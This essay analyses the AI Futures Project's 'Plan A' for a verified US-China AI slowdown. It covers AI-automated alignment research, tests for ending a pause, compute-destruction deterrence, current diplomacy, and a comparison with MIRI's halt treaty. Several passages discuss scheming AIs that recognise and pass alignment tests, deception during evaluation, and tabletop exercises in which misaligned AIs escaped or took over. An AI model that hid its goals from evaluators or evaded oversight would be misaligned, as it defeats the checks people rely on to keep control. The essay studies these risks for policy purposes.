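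The largest effort comes after people have good reason to think the AIs are honest. Kokotajlo's billion AIs, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking in a year. They would reach Alexander's figure of tens of billions of researcher-years in a few months. They might develop new mathematics, or AI designs that people can understand from the start. The best result would be a system that researchers could prove to be aligned, or at least corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it and switch it off.

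People could examine almost none of this work directly. If 10,000 people supervised it, each would be responsible for ten million researcher-years of work each year. They would have to rely on AIs to choose what was worth reading, so any dishonesty in the AIs that researchers had missed earlier could affect everything.

### How well AI can do alignment research

Two of the scenario's authors find that today's AIs are better at coding and at improving AI systems than at safety research. They expect AIs to be generally weaker at tasks whose results are hard to measure, which include a lot of safety research.

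An AI trying to make a program faster can run it, measure how long it takes and try again. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a superintelligence would remain aligned, and a fault that a capable model is hiding may not affect any measurement. Conceptual work is especially hard to check, because AIs can be quite good at producing philosophy that sounds valid but isn't.

Safety research may therefore speed up less than AI research as a whole. In one rough estimate, the speed-up for safety is the speed-up for AI research raised to the power of 0.6. If AI made AI research 15 times as fast, safety research would become only about five times as fast.

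In a race, safety work would fall further behind capability research every month. This matters less under Plan A because the ceiling limits how far capability research can advance, but slower safety work could still make the pause longer than the scenario assumes.

Plan A also needs AIs that can both do research and judge it. A billion AIs that can improve any score but can't tell a promising idea from a useless one would produce an enormous amount of research on the wrong questions. Asking many copies to vote wouldn't help much, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Human researchers could choose the directions, but that would slow the work to closer to human speed, and the plan depends on it moving much faster. The parties could require AIs to do well on tests of judgement before the largest stage of research starts. In one test, an AI might try to rediscover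 safety research that people have done but not published. In another, it might develop ideas about AI strategy using only what people knew in 2005, and evaluators would check whether those ideas look sensible in hindsight.

### Tests for ending the pause

Ending the pause involves two separate decisions. In *Introducing Plan A*, governments first give AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, around 2040. Human leaders would still run day-to-day policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The second decision, to build superintelligence, comes later and requires stronger evidence, because a method that works for AIs as capable as top experts may fail for far more capable ones. The scenario puts the two decisions close together mainly to keep the story moving.

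For handing over authority, Redwood Research gives a useful standard. The AIs must not be scheming, and must be aligned and effective enough at the most important tasks, which include aligning the next generation, gaining more time for that work and making good strategic decisions. Governments could look for evidence of this in several ways:

- observing how the AIs behave when they seem to believe nobody is watching
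- examining their internal activity for signs of deception
- trying the same methods on AIs that researchers have deliberately made deceptive
- having teams in other countries repeat the whole assessment

The weakness is that a capable misaligned AI could pass. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the AIs are misaligned, and that aligned AIs pass a test 99% of the time. If misaligned AIs pass 10% of the time, a pass should lower people's estimate of the chance of misalignment to about 2.5%. If misaligned AIs recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass should lower the estimate to about 19%. More tests of the same kind add little, because an AI that recognises one can probably recognise the others.

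Methods that examine an AI's internal activity may be harder to fool, but a method that catches AIs that researchers trained to lie might miss one whose deception developed naturally. The AIs may also have helped design these methods. Doing this work with AIs that other companies trained separately would reduce this problem, but if every company copies the same published training methods, their AIs may share the same faults.

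Under total research transparency, tests can end up in the training data of later models. Regulators should therefore keep some tests secret until they have used them, then publish them so that outsiders can check the results.

A mathematical proof would be better evidence, because people could check it with a fairly simple program and wouldn't have to trust whoever wrote it. An AI could still prove something slightly different from what people wanted. Honesty is hard to define mathematically, and people would have to confirm that the theorem describes the actual system rather than a simplified version.

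If a full proof isn't possible, Kokotajlo suggests a chain of trust, in which a trusted AI designs a better-aligned successor, which designs the next, and so on. This works only if errors are extremely rare. If each generation has a 1% chance of going wrong, a chain of 20 generations has about an 18% chance of failing.

Other countries would also need to believe both that the AI was aligned and that its goals were reasonably good for them. Kokotajlo points out that if they thought the United States would build superintelligence and use it to conquer the world, they would destroy the chips. Alexander suggests that each country might give its AIs its own values, or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and let the AIs bargain over any conflicts, but this might not do much to reassure a government with fewer or weaker AIs.

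### If nobody can pass the tests

Kokotajlo accepts that there may be no robust solution to alignment, even with a huge amount of AI help. In that case, Plan A would extend the pause. Governments could keep using top-expert AIs without making anything more capable.

Alexander says that if the AIs need until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, people should give them that time. But this assumes that governments have already given trusted AIs the final say over weapons, which would greatly reduce the usual dangers of a long delay. If people can't trust the AIs that far, they have to maintain an ordinary agreement between rival governments after 2040, with all the risks of collapse and cheating that made a ten-year limit attractive.

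The AI Futures Project lists other conditions that might end versions of a full halt, including reliable lie detectors, human uploads (working copies of human minds in software) and intelligence enhancement. Plan A could adopt some of these as fallbacks. None would prove that a superintelligence was aligned, but people with better minds or better ways to detect lies might be able to do the remaining alignment work. In *Against SURA*, Alexander also mentions fortifying a global pause so that it can last indefinitely.

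But leaders may be unwilling to wait. In another tabletop exercise, AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align the next generation and recommended a pause, but the people playing the chief executives insisted on going faster to win. Plan A should reduce that pressure by removing the race, though leaders will still be tempted to declare success. The pause should therefore continue unless both governments vote to end it, so that a disagreement leads to more delay. The vote should come some time after the deciding evidence is public, so that critics have time to find mistakes.

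### The 15% estimate

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carry out Plan A. He compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", and one bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17% chance. He says that people give different answers, and nobody has a way to calculate the number. He is one of the plan's strongest supporters, but he doesn't consider it safe. He supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

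Greenblatt's 7% estimate for Plan A covers only an AI takeover, and he made it nine months before the detailed scenario came out. Kokotajlo's figure may include other disasters, so their views may be closer than their figures.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators mistake a dangerous AI for a safe one and approve it. He thinks this is most likely to happen fairly early in the agreement, before scientists and regulators have had much practice. The next most likely failure is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI.

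If he is right about early mistakes, the governments should be especially cautious with the first few rises, even though the models will be weaker then. They could begin with one small rise, spend a full year studying what went wrong, and then raise the ceiling every six months. Some mistakes made while AI is weak would be useful, since regulators could learn from them without losing control.

### Pausing earlier, or for longer

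One objection is that pausing at top-expert level would be too late. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect officials to approve misaligned AIs before then. Pausing at a lower level would leave more room for error in containment, and weaker AIs could still do some of the alignment work, such as experiments whose results are easy to check.

The argument against pausing at a lower capability level is that weaker AIs might not make enough progress before political support disappears. The AI Futures Project has run about ten exercises that begin with the United States and China wanting something like Plan A. In one, the players drastically cut the compute used for AI development, but without the transparency needed to see what developers were doing with it. Few people could work with the AIs, and the AIs couldn't automate alignment research. After several years with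 little progress, a new administration removed the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening roughly twice. Because the players had given up transparency as well as compute, the result doesn't show that a pause at a lower level would fail, but it does suggest that a pause needs to produce visible progress.

The parties could treat top-expert level as a maximum and pause earlier if testers start to defeat the containment and nobody can fix it within a few months. This would be better than choosing an exact level for the pause now, because nobody knows how well containment will work on AIs that don't exist yet.

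Another objection is that ten years is too short, even with help from AI. Kokotajlo shares this doubt. Finishing in time depends on having honest AIs to do the research by about 2035. If those AIs then need a few years to find a solution that holds for superintelligence, the work finishes close to 2040. If making them honest takes two years longer than he expects, only three years remain for the hardest research and for checking the results. When asked for his overall view, including the chance that nothing like Plan A happens, he said people are not going to solve these problems in time.

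## Why the United States and China would sign and keep the agreement

Kokotajlo is pessimistic partly because of politics. He told 80,000 Hours that any major deal with China seems unlikely, as does making companies go much slower than they could. But he thinks both governments could come to want an agreement, for somewhat different reasons.

### What each side would gain and give up

China's main reason to sign is that it is behind. According to Tom Davidson's response to Plan A for Forethought, the scenario gives the United States about 80% of the world's AI compute before the deal and China 8%. By 2040 the United States has 35%, China has 20%, and other countries have the rest. American companies would also have to publish their methods. Plan A therefore offers China something fairly close to a tie, and inspectors would enforce it.

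Chinese leaders won't want a tie if they expect to win, though. Kokotajlo guesses that they don't take loss of control very seriously now and think that time favors them. Either belief could change. More incidents like the Hugging Face break-in might convince them that the danger is real. And if superintelligence seems only a few years away, an industrial advantage whose benefits would arrive over decades won't reassure them much.

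The United States' main reason to refuse is its lead over China, which may be short. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of the race to be far ahead, and AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that export controls only postpone the day when China has very powerful AI. If so, the United States will lose its lead anyway and should trade it while it is still worth something. But even a six-month lead could be decisive if it lasts until an intelligence explosion, so an official who expects one soon might prefer to keep the lead.

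NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, objects to the whole approach because it sees AI as a contest between industries over chips, factories, talent and energy, which arms control was not designed for. That is a fair description of AI in general, but under Plan A inspectors would mainly count chips and watch data centres, which is closer to traditional arms control than NIPP suggests.

Kokotajlo has two arguments for an American security official who doubts that AI will escape human control. First, a president or chief executive who commanded a superintelligence might end American democracy, and that democracy is one reason people want the United States to beat China. Second, a rival that expected to lose everything might start a war before the superintelligence was ready.

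A rough calculation shows how much depends on what each government believes. Suppose winning the race is worth 1, and losing it or suffering an AI catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose also that an agreement produces a tie and cuts the chance of catastrophe to a third of its level in a race.

| Government's view | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Signing makes sense if a tie is worth more than |
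|---|---|---|---|
| United States, slightly worried | 10% | 90% | 0.84 |
| United States, very worried | 60% | 90% | 0.45 |
| China, expecting to catch up | 10% | 70% | 0.65 |
| China, expecting to lose | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |

A Chinese government that expects to lose should accept almost any tie, even if it thinks AI is fairly safe. If the American government expects to win, it probably has to be frightened of AI before it will accept one. This fits Kokotajlo's guess that the United States is less likely to end up wanting a deal. The calculation leaves out the risk that the agreement collapses, and that risk would make both sides more reluctant to sign.

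Fear of catastrophe might not be enough either. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they consider certain defeat worse. That is plausible when a state cannot stop its rival, but if it can verify that the rival has stopped too, stopping no longer means defeat.

A leader's interests may also differ from the country's. Kokotajlo admits that a president or chief executive who hopes to control the superintelligence has some reason to race, although they might lose the resulting power struggle. In one of his group's tabletop exercises, the American president became a dictator and then agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world between them. A deal between the two leaders therefore wouldn't necessarily be good for their citizens.

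### Whether leaders would accept the premise

In a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that the scenario assumes too much about politicians. They would have to believe that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy is therefore also China policy, but the reader thinks most politicians see AI and China as separate subjects. The reader adds that even the widespread view of China as America's most important foreign challenge hasn't had much effect on policy, since the United States has recently gone to war with Iran and intervened in Venezuela.

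About half of this objection no longer holds. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, for President Trump, AI is a race in which staying ahead of China counts most, so he does connect the two subjects. But he uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so his using the term doesn't show that he expects AI to become far better than people. An agreement needs leaders who think that winning the race could be a disaster, and a leader can accept that there is a race without thinking that.

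Kokotajlo hopes that opinions can change quickly. The Trump administration had opposed almost all AI regulation, then abruptly used export controls to stop the deployment of an Anthropic model. A government that changes its position this quickly could also reverse it later. In the roughly 100 exercises his group has run, the players quite often agreed to a drastic shutdown, but usually too late, for instance after a superintelligent AI had escaped. Exercises can't show what real leaders would do, but it seems plausible that they would also wait for an incident.

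The same reader thinks that a frightened government would take over the AI companies instead of regulating them. The Defense Production Act already lets the US government direct private industry for national defence, many voters dislike AI companies, and the candidate with the simplest proposal often wins. The reader also sees a contradiction in Plan A, because a president who believes in dangerous superintelligence would not leave it in private hands, and one who doesn't has no reason to make a deal with China.

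The prediction is more convincing than the contradiction. The US government could take over its AI companies and still sign, since Chinese inspectors could check a state-owned data centre just as they could a private one. But a takeover would undermine Plan A's other aim, preventing concentration of power. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that several leading companies in a single country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government might nationalise them all.

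Part of his answer is to let companies in other countries catch up. He also suggests a law that would give the president power to stop an intelligence explosion, with the Supreme Court or a congressional committee overseeing how the president uses it. Congress would need to pass this law before a crisis, because a president who already controlled the companies would have little reason to accept oversight.

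### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials were discussing AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). During the visit, the two presidents agreed to establish a U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, described the same two steps in *Urgent* (2026) but called the technology "artificial intelligence", although the White House said both sides had agreed to the name "super intelligence".

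These were modest steps. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might help keep disputes from escalating. Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

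On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out somewhat more specific plans for the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

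Trump and Xi met again that week in Shenzhen. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military action by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement includes other, unspecified safeguards. It goes further than President Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, described in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

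The dialogue's next session was due in November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it still hadn't taken place on November 17, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

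| What a slowdown needs | What the two governments have agreed |
|---|---|
| A limit on how capable new models may be | Nothing |
| A declaration of each side's chips and data centres | Nothing |
| Inspectors in each other's data centres | Nothing |
| Shared evidence about dangerous models | An incident channel, and plans to exchange testing methods |
| Penalties for violations | Nothing |
| Limits on military use | Human involvement in military decisions |

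This is very far from a slowdown, because neither government has promised to delay any model or make one smaller. The incident channel could still be useful practice, since officials who have sorted out a few false alarms together should be better prepared for a real incident.

The new chip controls could help or hinder an agreement. Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made cooperation less likely so far, mainly because of smuggling. If the Chinese government doesn't know where its country's chips are, it can't prove that it isn't hiding them, even if it sincerely wants a deal. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. If Chinese companies replace rented chips with smuggled ones, a later agreement will be harder to verify, but if they end up with fewer chips, China will fall further behind and have more reason to sign.

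### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He changed his mind partly because of Richard Ngo's criticism that Plan A concedes too much by treating a deal with China as the first step. Many Americans want AI regulation whatever China does. A country that has already accepted some of the burden is also easier to believe than one that proposes a slowdown while racing. Regulating at home first also brings benefits immediately, which matters if a breakthrough might come during negotiations.

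He imagines American diplomats pointing out to China that the new rules are already helping it by slowing its competitors, and asking it for a plan within four weeks for doing something similar. Four weeks seems very short, given that the two governments have not yet defined an AI incident.

Kokotajlo responds to the usual objection, that China would catch up, by saying he expects it to do so only slowly, because Chinese developers get much of their progress from the United States by copying public ideas, distilling American models and, he assumes, spying. If American progress slows, Chinese developers have less to copy.

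Suppose both countries now advance at the same speed, with the United States six months ahead, and new rules cut American progress by half. If three-quarters of Chinese progress depends on American work, China slows to about 63% of its old speed and needs four years to catch up. If only a quarter does, it needs 16 months, and if none does, a year. So even in the worst case, the United States would have some time to see whether China was willing to match its rules. Congress could limit the risk by requiring a review after six months.

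The AI Futures Project originally gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. In the August Lawfare interview, the host said that after the Hugging Face incident Kokotajlo had raised his estimate from 15% to 18% and cut the chance of an unrestricted race from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo did not dispute these figures. A three-point rise in such a rough guess means very little, and the estimate is still within the original range. Since then, the September agreement has made diplomacy look slightly more promising, but there would be much less time for it if companies automate AI research in 2027, as forecasts say they could.

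### The Consortium

Kokotajlo compares the arrangement he wants to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two countries distrusted each other, and the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project throughout. But their officials were in constant contact about who would attack where and who would supply what. Under Plan A, hundreds of American and Chinese officials would talk continually, instead of signing a treaty and going home.

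Each country would still regulate its own companies. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the monitors in research data centres might come from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland as well as the United States and China. Having monitors from several countries would make it harder for either power to invent a violation or ignore one.

The agreement starts between the United States and China, which consult other governments from the beginning. Within a year or two, it grows to include most major countries, forming what the scenario calls the Consortium. It particularly needs countries with large AI programmes and those essential to the chip supply chain, since any of them could help a member cheat.

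Countries that join would get access to published research and some say over what happens in the data centres. Their companies could catch up with the leaders. They would also receive money, because the United States extends its citizens' dividend to other countries as foreign aid. Foreigners receive less than Americans in the scenario, which Kokotajlo describes as a prediction rather than a recommendation. He would like the payments to become equal in the long run.

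How much power each member would have is still vague. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A only half of a deal, because the plan explains in detail how governments would see and threaten to destroy each other's compute, but says almost nothing about how they would make decisions. Kokotajlo accepts that his team left much of this open. Negotiators wouldn't need to settle every voting rule in advance, but they would at least need to agree on who can demand an inspection, who judges the evidence, and how long that may take.

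### Responding to a suspicious finding

Plan A mostly leaves the response to bargaining, as it does in the dispute over AIs that learn on the job, and governments would destroy data centres only to prevent something even worse. They would probably behave this way whatever the treaty said. But in an emergency, officials would have to work out a response while the other side might still be training a dangerous model.

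A written scale of responses would help. It might look like this:

| Finding | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| A broken sensor or a single failed check | The operator explains and makes repairs within days | Inspectors |
| Repeated failures, or chips missing from a declared site | The affected machines stop while a joint team investigates | Either main government |
| Proof of forbidden training | The site closes, and the country loses permits for new compute | A Consortium vote |
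| Refusal to admit inspectors | Other members stop supplying chips and chip-making equipment | A Consortium vote |
| Strong signs of an intelligence explosion | The country's new data centres stop at once, with destruction as the last resort | The threatened government |

Taking away permits could deter most cheating without ending the agreement. Suppose a country secretly misuses 50,000 H100-equivalents and would lose permits for ten times as many if caught. If its goal is more compute, cheating is not worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 9%. The penalty would not deter a government that expected its secret project to produce superintelligence before anyone found it.

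### How mutually assured compute destruction would work

What the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction is meant to deter that kind of cheating. The United States and China would each be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. Each would keep roughly the compute it had at the start.

Under Plan A, new chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Each country would also build its new data centres within the other's reach, the United States somewhere like Mongolia and China somewhere like Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's sites. The owners would probably destroy their own chips first to prevent capture, but they would lose the chips either way.

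Putting the sites abroad is meant to make their destruction less likely to start a war. If the United States kept its data centres in Northern Virginia, China might have to fire missiles at the outskirts of Washington to destroy them. Host countries would get money, jobs and some influence over AI, and would be able to physically destroy the sites. But Canadians, for example, might reasonably object to living near a target. Kokotajlo isn't committed to any particular host country and thinks some government would accept the offer.

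Unless the compute added during a long slowdown were removed, a race that resumed afterward would run far faster than one today. If the world's AI compute doubles every year, it grows 1,024-fold in ten years. The table applies two estimates of how compute affects speed, Kokotajlo's and Forethought's higher one, to an intelligence explosion that would take a year on the compute available when the deal begins.

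| Deal collapses after | Growth in compute | Explosion takes (ten times the compute is three times as fast) | Explosion takes (five times as fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8-fold | 135 days | 85 days |
| 5 years | 32-fold | 70 days | 32 days |
| 10 years | 1,024-fold | 13 days | 3 days |

Compute grows about 10,000-fold by 2040 in the scenario, so the last row is slightly optimistic. People would have between a few hours and a few days to notice a problem and stop it.

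Destroying the new data centres would not remove the published algorithms, and copies of the newest models might survive. If the deal collapsed in 2036, countries would start racing again with AI at about the level of top experts, which in the scenario is only two months of racing away from superintelligence. Kokotajlo argues that the world would still be no worse off than without a deal, because researchers would understand alignment better. This seems reasonable if alignment research has gone well, but destroying the data centres would delay superintelligence by much less than the phrase "return to 2029" implies.

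### The comparison with mutual assured AI malfunction

Mutually assured compute destruction resembles an earlier proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which they argued is relatively easy to do. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls compute destruction "a version of MAIM", but the two differ in important ways.

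| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM | Compute destruction in Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need an agreement? | No | No | Yes |
| What sets it off? | A nuclear attack | A rival's attempt to dominate through AI | The same, or the collapse of the deal |
| What happens? | The victim strikes back | The rival sabotages the project | Both sides probably lose their new data centres |
| Where does the evidence come from? | Radar and satellites | Mostly spies | Inspectors and public records |

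MAIM has the advantage that a government can carry it out alone, perhaps without losing any of its own data centres. But the rival doesn't know which acts of sabotage to expect, and may mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Plan A would settle the targets and methods beforehand and give both governments better evidence. The threat of MAIM would remain under Plan A, since either country could still attack the other's data centres.

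### Whether a government would go through with it

Davidson, whose group agrees with much of Plan A, thinks governments would probably not carry out the threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. Fear of retaliation stops a country from launching a nuclear attack first, but with compute it would stop the victim from punishing a cheat. Suppose the United States secretly starts an intelligence explosion and China finds out. If China destroys the American data centres, the United States will destroy China's, so China may prefer to keep its own and join the race.

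Destroying the new data centres would also leave China in a weaker position. In 2040, the United States has less than twice as much compute as China with the new data centres, but ten times as much if only the old ones remain. The United States might also have already copied its improved models to a safe place. China would therefore be giving up most of its compute with little hope of winning the race that followed, so its main reason would have to be fear of misaligned AI.

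The economic cost would be enormous. After ten annual doublings, 99.9% of the world's AI compute would be new, and all of it would be a target for destruction. By then, AIs and robots would be doing most of the work in the economy. Davidson adds that governments would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, because otherwise the cheat could quickly rebuild. He points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied against export controls on its chips, and the lobbying against destroying most of the economy would be far stronger.

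The threat to destroy data centres becomes less believable each year, just as the growth of compute makes it more necessary. Having a lot to lose does discourage governments from destroying data centres over a trade dispute, as Kokotajlo wants. He also expects the growing benefits to give both sides more reason to stay in the agreement. But a government that is sure its rival won't retaliate can hope to leave the agreement and keep the benefits.

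Kokotajlo accepts that one side might break the agreement, betting that the other would not enforce it. A new American president might announce that researchers had made enough progress on alignment and let companies begin an intelligence explosion. Other governments would have doubts but might decide that it would probably be fine and do nothing. If those governments judge the risk well, he is right that this would still be much better than today's race, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem.

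Ambiguous evidence makes the decision harder still. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each month that a country has started a secret intelligence explosion. The monitoring system detects 90% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other months. An alarm then has only about an 8% chance of being real. Few leaders would destroy most of their economy on those odds. If a second check of the same quality, based on different equipment, also raised an alarm, the chance would rise to about 89%. But the second check might take several days, and by then the explosion could be over.

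Davidson suggests that as compute grows, highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres without waiting for a human decision. Automating the strikes would make the threat more credible, but if the chance of a false alarm were 1% each month, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 70%. It would also contradict what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about keeping humans involved in military decisions. It would mean trusting an AI with a decision that could ruin the world economy, years before Plan A expects people to trust AIs with their weapons.

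The arrangement gets more complicated once other countries catch up. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of China but not of the United States, the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European violation. Davidson worries that China and Europe might cheat together. A cheating country could also disable the switches in its chips. It could send troops to defend its data centres too, so Davidson would ban each country's forces from the country hosting its data centres and from the surrounding area.

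Using the codes to switch chips off temporarily might be better. After the first alarm, either government could stop the other's research data centres for three days while inspectors made a second check. A false alarm would interrupt research for three days, but most of the economy would carry on because the data centres that serve customers would keep running. If the second check confirmed the violation, the chips would stay off while the governments decided what to do. Each side should have only a few stops a year, so that it couldn't use them to hold back a competitor. Engineers would still need to show that the other side couldn't secretly disable the switch.

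Governments could also allow compute to grow more slowly. If it doubled every two years instead of every year, it would grow 32-fold in a decade. An intelligence explosion would then take 1 to 2.5 months instead of 3 to 13 days, giving officials time to investigate before they did anything irreversible. But the economy would also grow more slowly, and economic growth is one of the main things Plan A offers governments in return for staying in the agreement.

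## How the terms differ from those of a full halt

Letting computing power grow more slowly would bring Plan A closer to a full halt, which stops the development of more capable general AI instead of slowing it. The most detailed proposal for a halt is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Kokotajlo and Larsen gave feedback on earlier versions. Like their own plan, the treaty starts with the United States and China, tracks AI chips from the factory, and sends inspectors into data centres. The two proposals differ mainly in what the inspectors would allow.

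### The terms of the draft treaty

The treaty's main limits apply to the FLOP used in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only methods from an agreed list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times the maximum compute. A thousand H100s could reach the maximum in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore chose a compute level that seemed safe and left some margin in case algorithms improve. There is precedent for setting limits below what countries already have, since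 the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre within 120 days. Sixteen H100s working efficiently would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision, though the treaty's governing council could limit production to replacements and a modest expansion.

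The treaty also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. This covers better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Officials would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. As a precedent, they cite the American rule that some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that rule is constitutional, so a similar one for AI would probably face a legal challenge.

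People could keep using existing models as long as inspectors could tell what the chips were doing. Otherwise the chips would stay off. Companies could still develop AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing diseases, designing drugs or driving cars, and some of these projects could get permission to exceed the training limit.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. Below it, a technical body would coordinate inspections, decide which research counts as dangerous, and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head of this body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only the council could amend the treaty.

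The consensus rule makes the halt hard to weaken, because the existing limits stay in force whenever the two countries disagree. But it also makes the halt hard to enforce against either country. A surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the council's consensus, so China could veto an inspection in China. Each country would still have its own intelligence agencies, and the treaty lets a country carry out sabotage or military strikes alone as a last resort. Enforcement between the two main powers would therefore depend largely on threats, as it does under Plan A.

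### The two agreements compared

| Clause | Draft halt treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | As soon as possible, before AI can automate AI research | 2029 in the scenario, around the time AI research becomes automated |
| Training | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP | A stop of about six months, then larger runs under a rising capability ceiling |
| Chip stock | Modest growth at most, if the council limits production | About 10,000 times as much compute by 2040 |
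| Algorithm research | Illegal if it makes general AI much more capable or cheaper to train | Legal, but developers publish it and governments can ban a method |
| Deployment | Existing models and specialised AI | New general models up to the ceiling |
| Verification | Every site above 16 H100-equivalents, and the researchers | Mostly larger sites, with constant monitoring of research data centres |
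| Length | No fixed end, possibly decades | About ten years, or longer if alignment is unsolved |
| Exit | Countries that leave give up their AI chips; the halt ends when both main powers agree that development is safe | If the deal fails, both sides destroy the compute they have added; the pause ends after tests of alignment |

Scher and colleagues wanted their treaty to start before AI could contribute much to AI research. In August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to, but METR's October assessment suggests that Anthropic's models have since passed that point. The draft concentrates on preventing training, but if models that are already running can do AI research, inspectors also have to check what people use them for. Scher and colleagues warned that this could become very expensive or even impossible. A halt that started now would probably have to withdraw the newest models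 or reliably prevent their use in AI research. One forum commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go back further, to models from before companies trained AI to reason step by step.

Verification would also differ. Under Plan A's thresholds, a government could spread 500,000 H100-equivalents among about 180 companies without any of them having to declare their chips. Under the draft treaty, it would have to split them into more than 31,000 separate groups of 16, and it couldn't connect the groups. The treaty's lower threshold is much safer, but inspectors would have to look for far smaller sites.

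Under a full halt, regulators would not have to judge whether a new and more capable model is safe, which is probably the hardest task in Plan A. This is the best argument that a halt has simpler rules, because inspectors can apply a numerical training limit without understanding the model.

The research ban is much less simple. Someone has to decide whether a cheaper way to train medical AI would also help general AI, and companies will argue about it. Still, a regulator that expects to make mistakes should prefer the mistakes of a halt, where a wrong refusal usually blocks some useful research, to those of Plan A, where a wrong approval could be catastrophic.

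### Whether AI can help with alignment

Plan A relies on AIs at the level of top experts to do most of its alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work but call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". The first AIs that can do the research may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. The AIs would also need to be aligned already, or people would have to get useful work out of misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues think neither is likely, and that it would be hard to be confident of either.

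The main reply is that a halt also needs a source of alignment research. If Kokotajlo is right that a decade of purely human work would probably not be enough, a halt would have to last much longer than Plan A. A halt also wouldn't avoid untrusted AIs altogether, because researchers would presumably use the models that were still legal. Those models are far better assistants than those available when Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, and nobody has shown that they are aligned.

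The disagreement is partly about the capability level at which to stop. One participant in the forum discussion accepted that if containment fails before AI reaches top-expert level, Plan A should pause at whatever lower level still works. For someone who thinks containment is already unreliable for today's models, that rule means stopping now, which is roughly the same policy as a halt. Experiments on current models could therefore settle some of this argument before anyone signs a treaty.

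### How long an agreement can last

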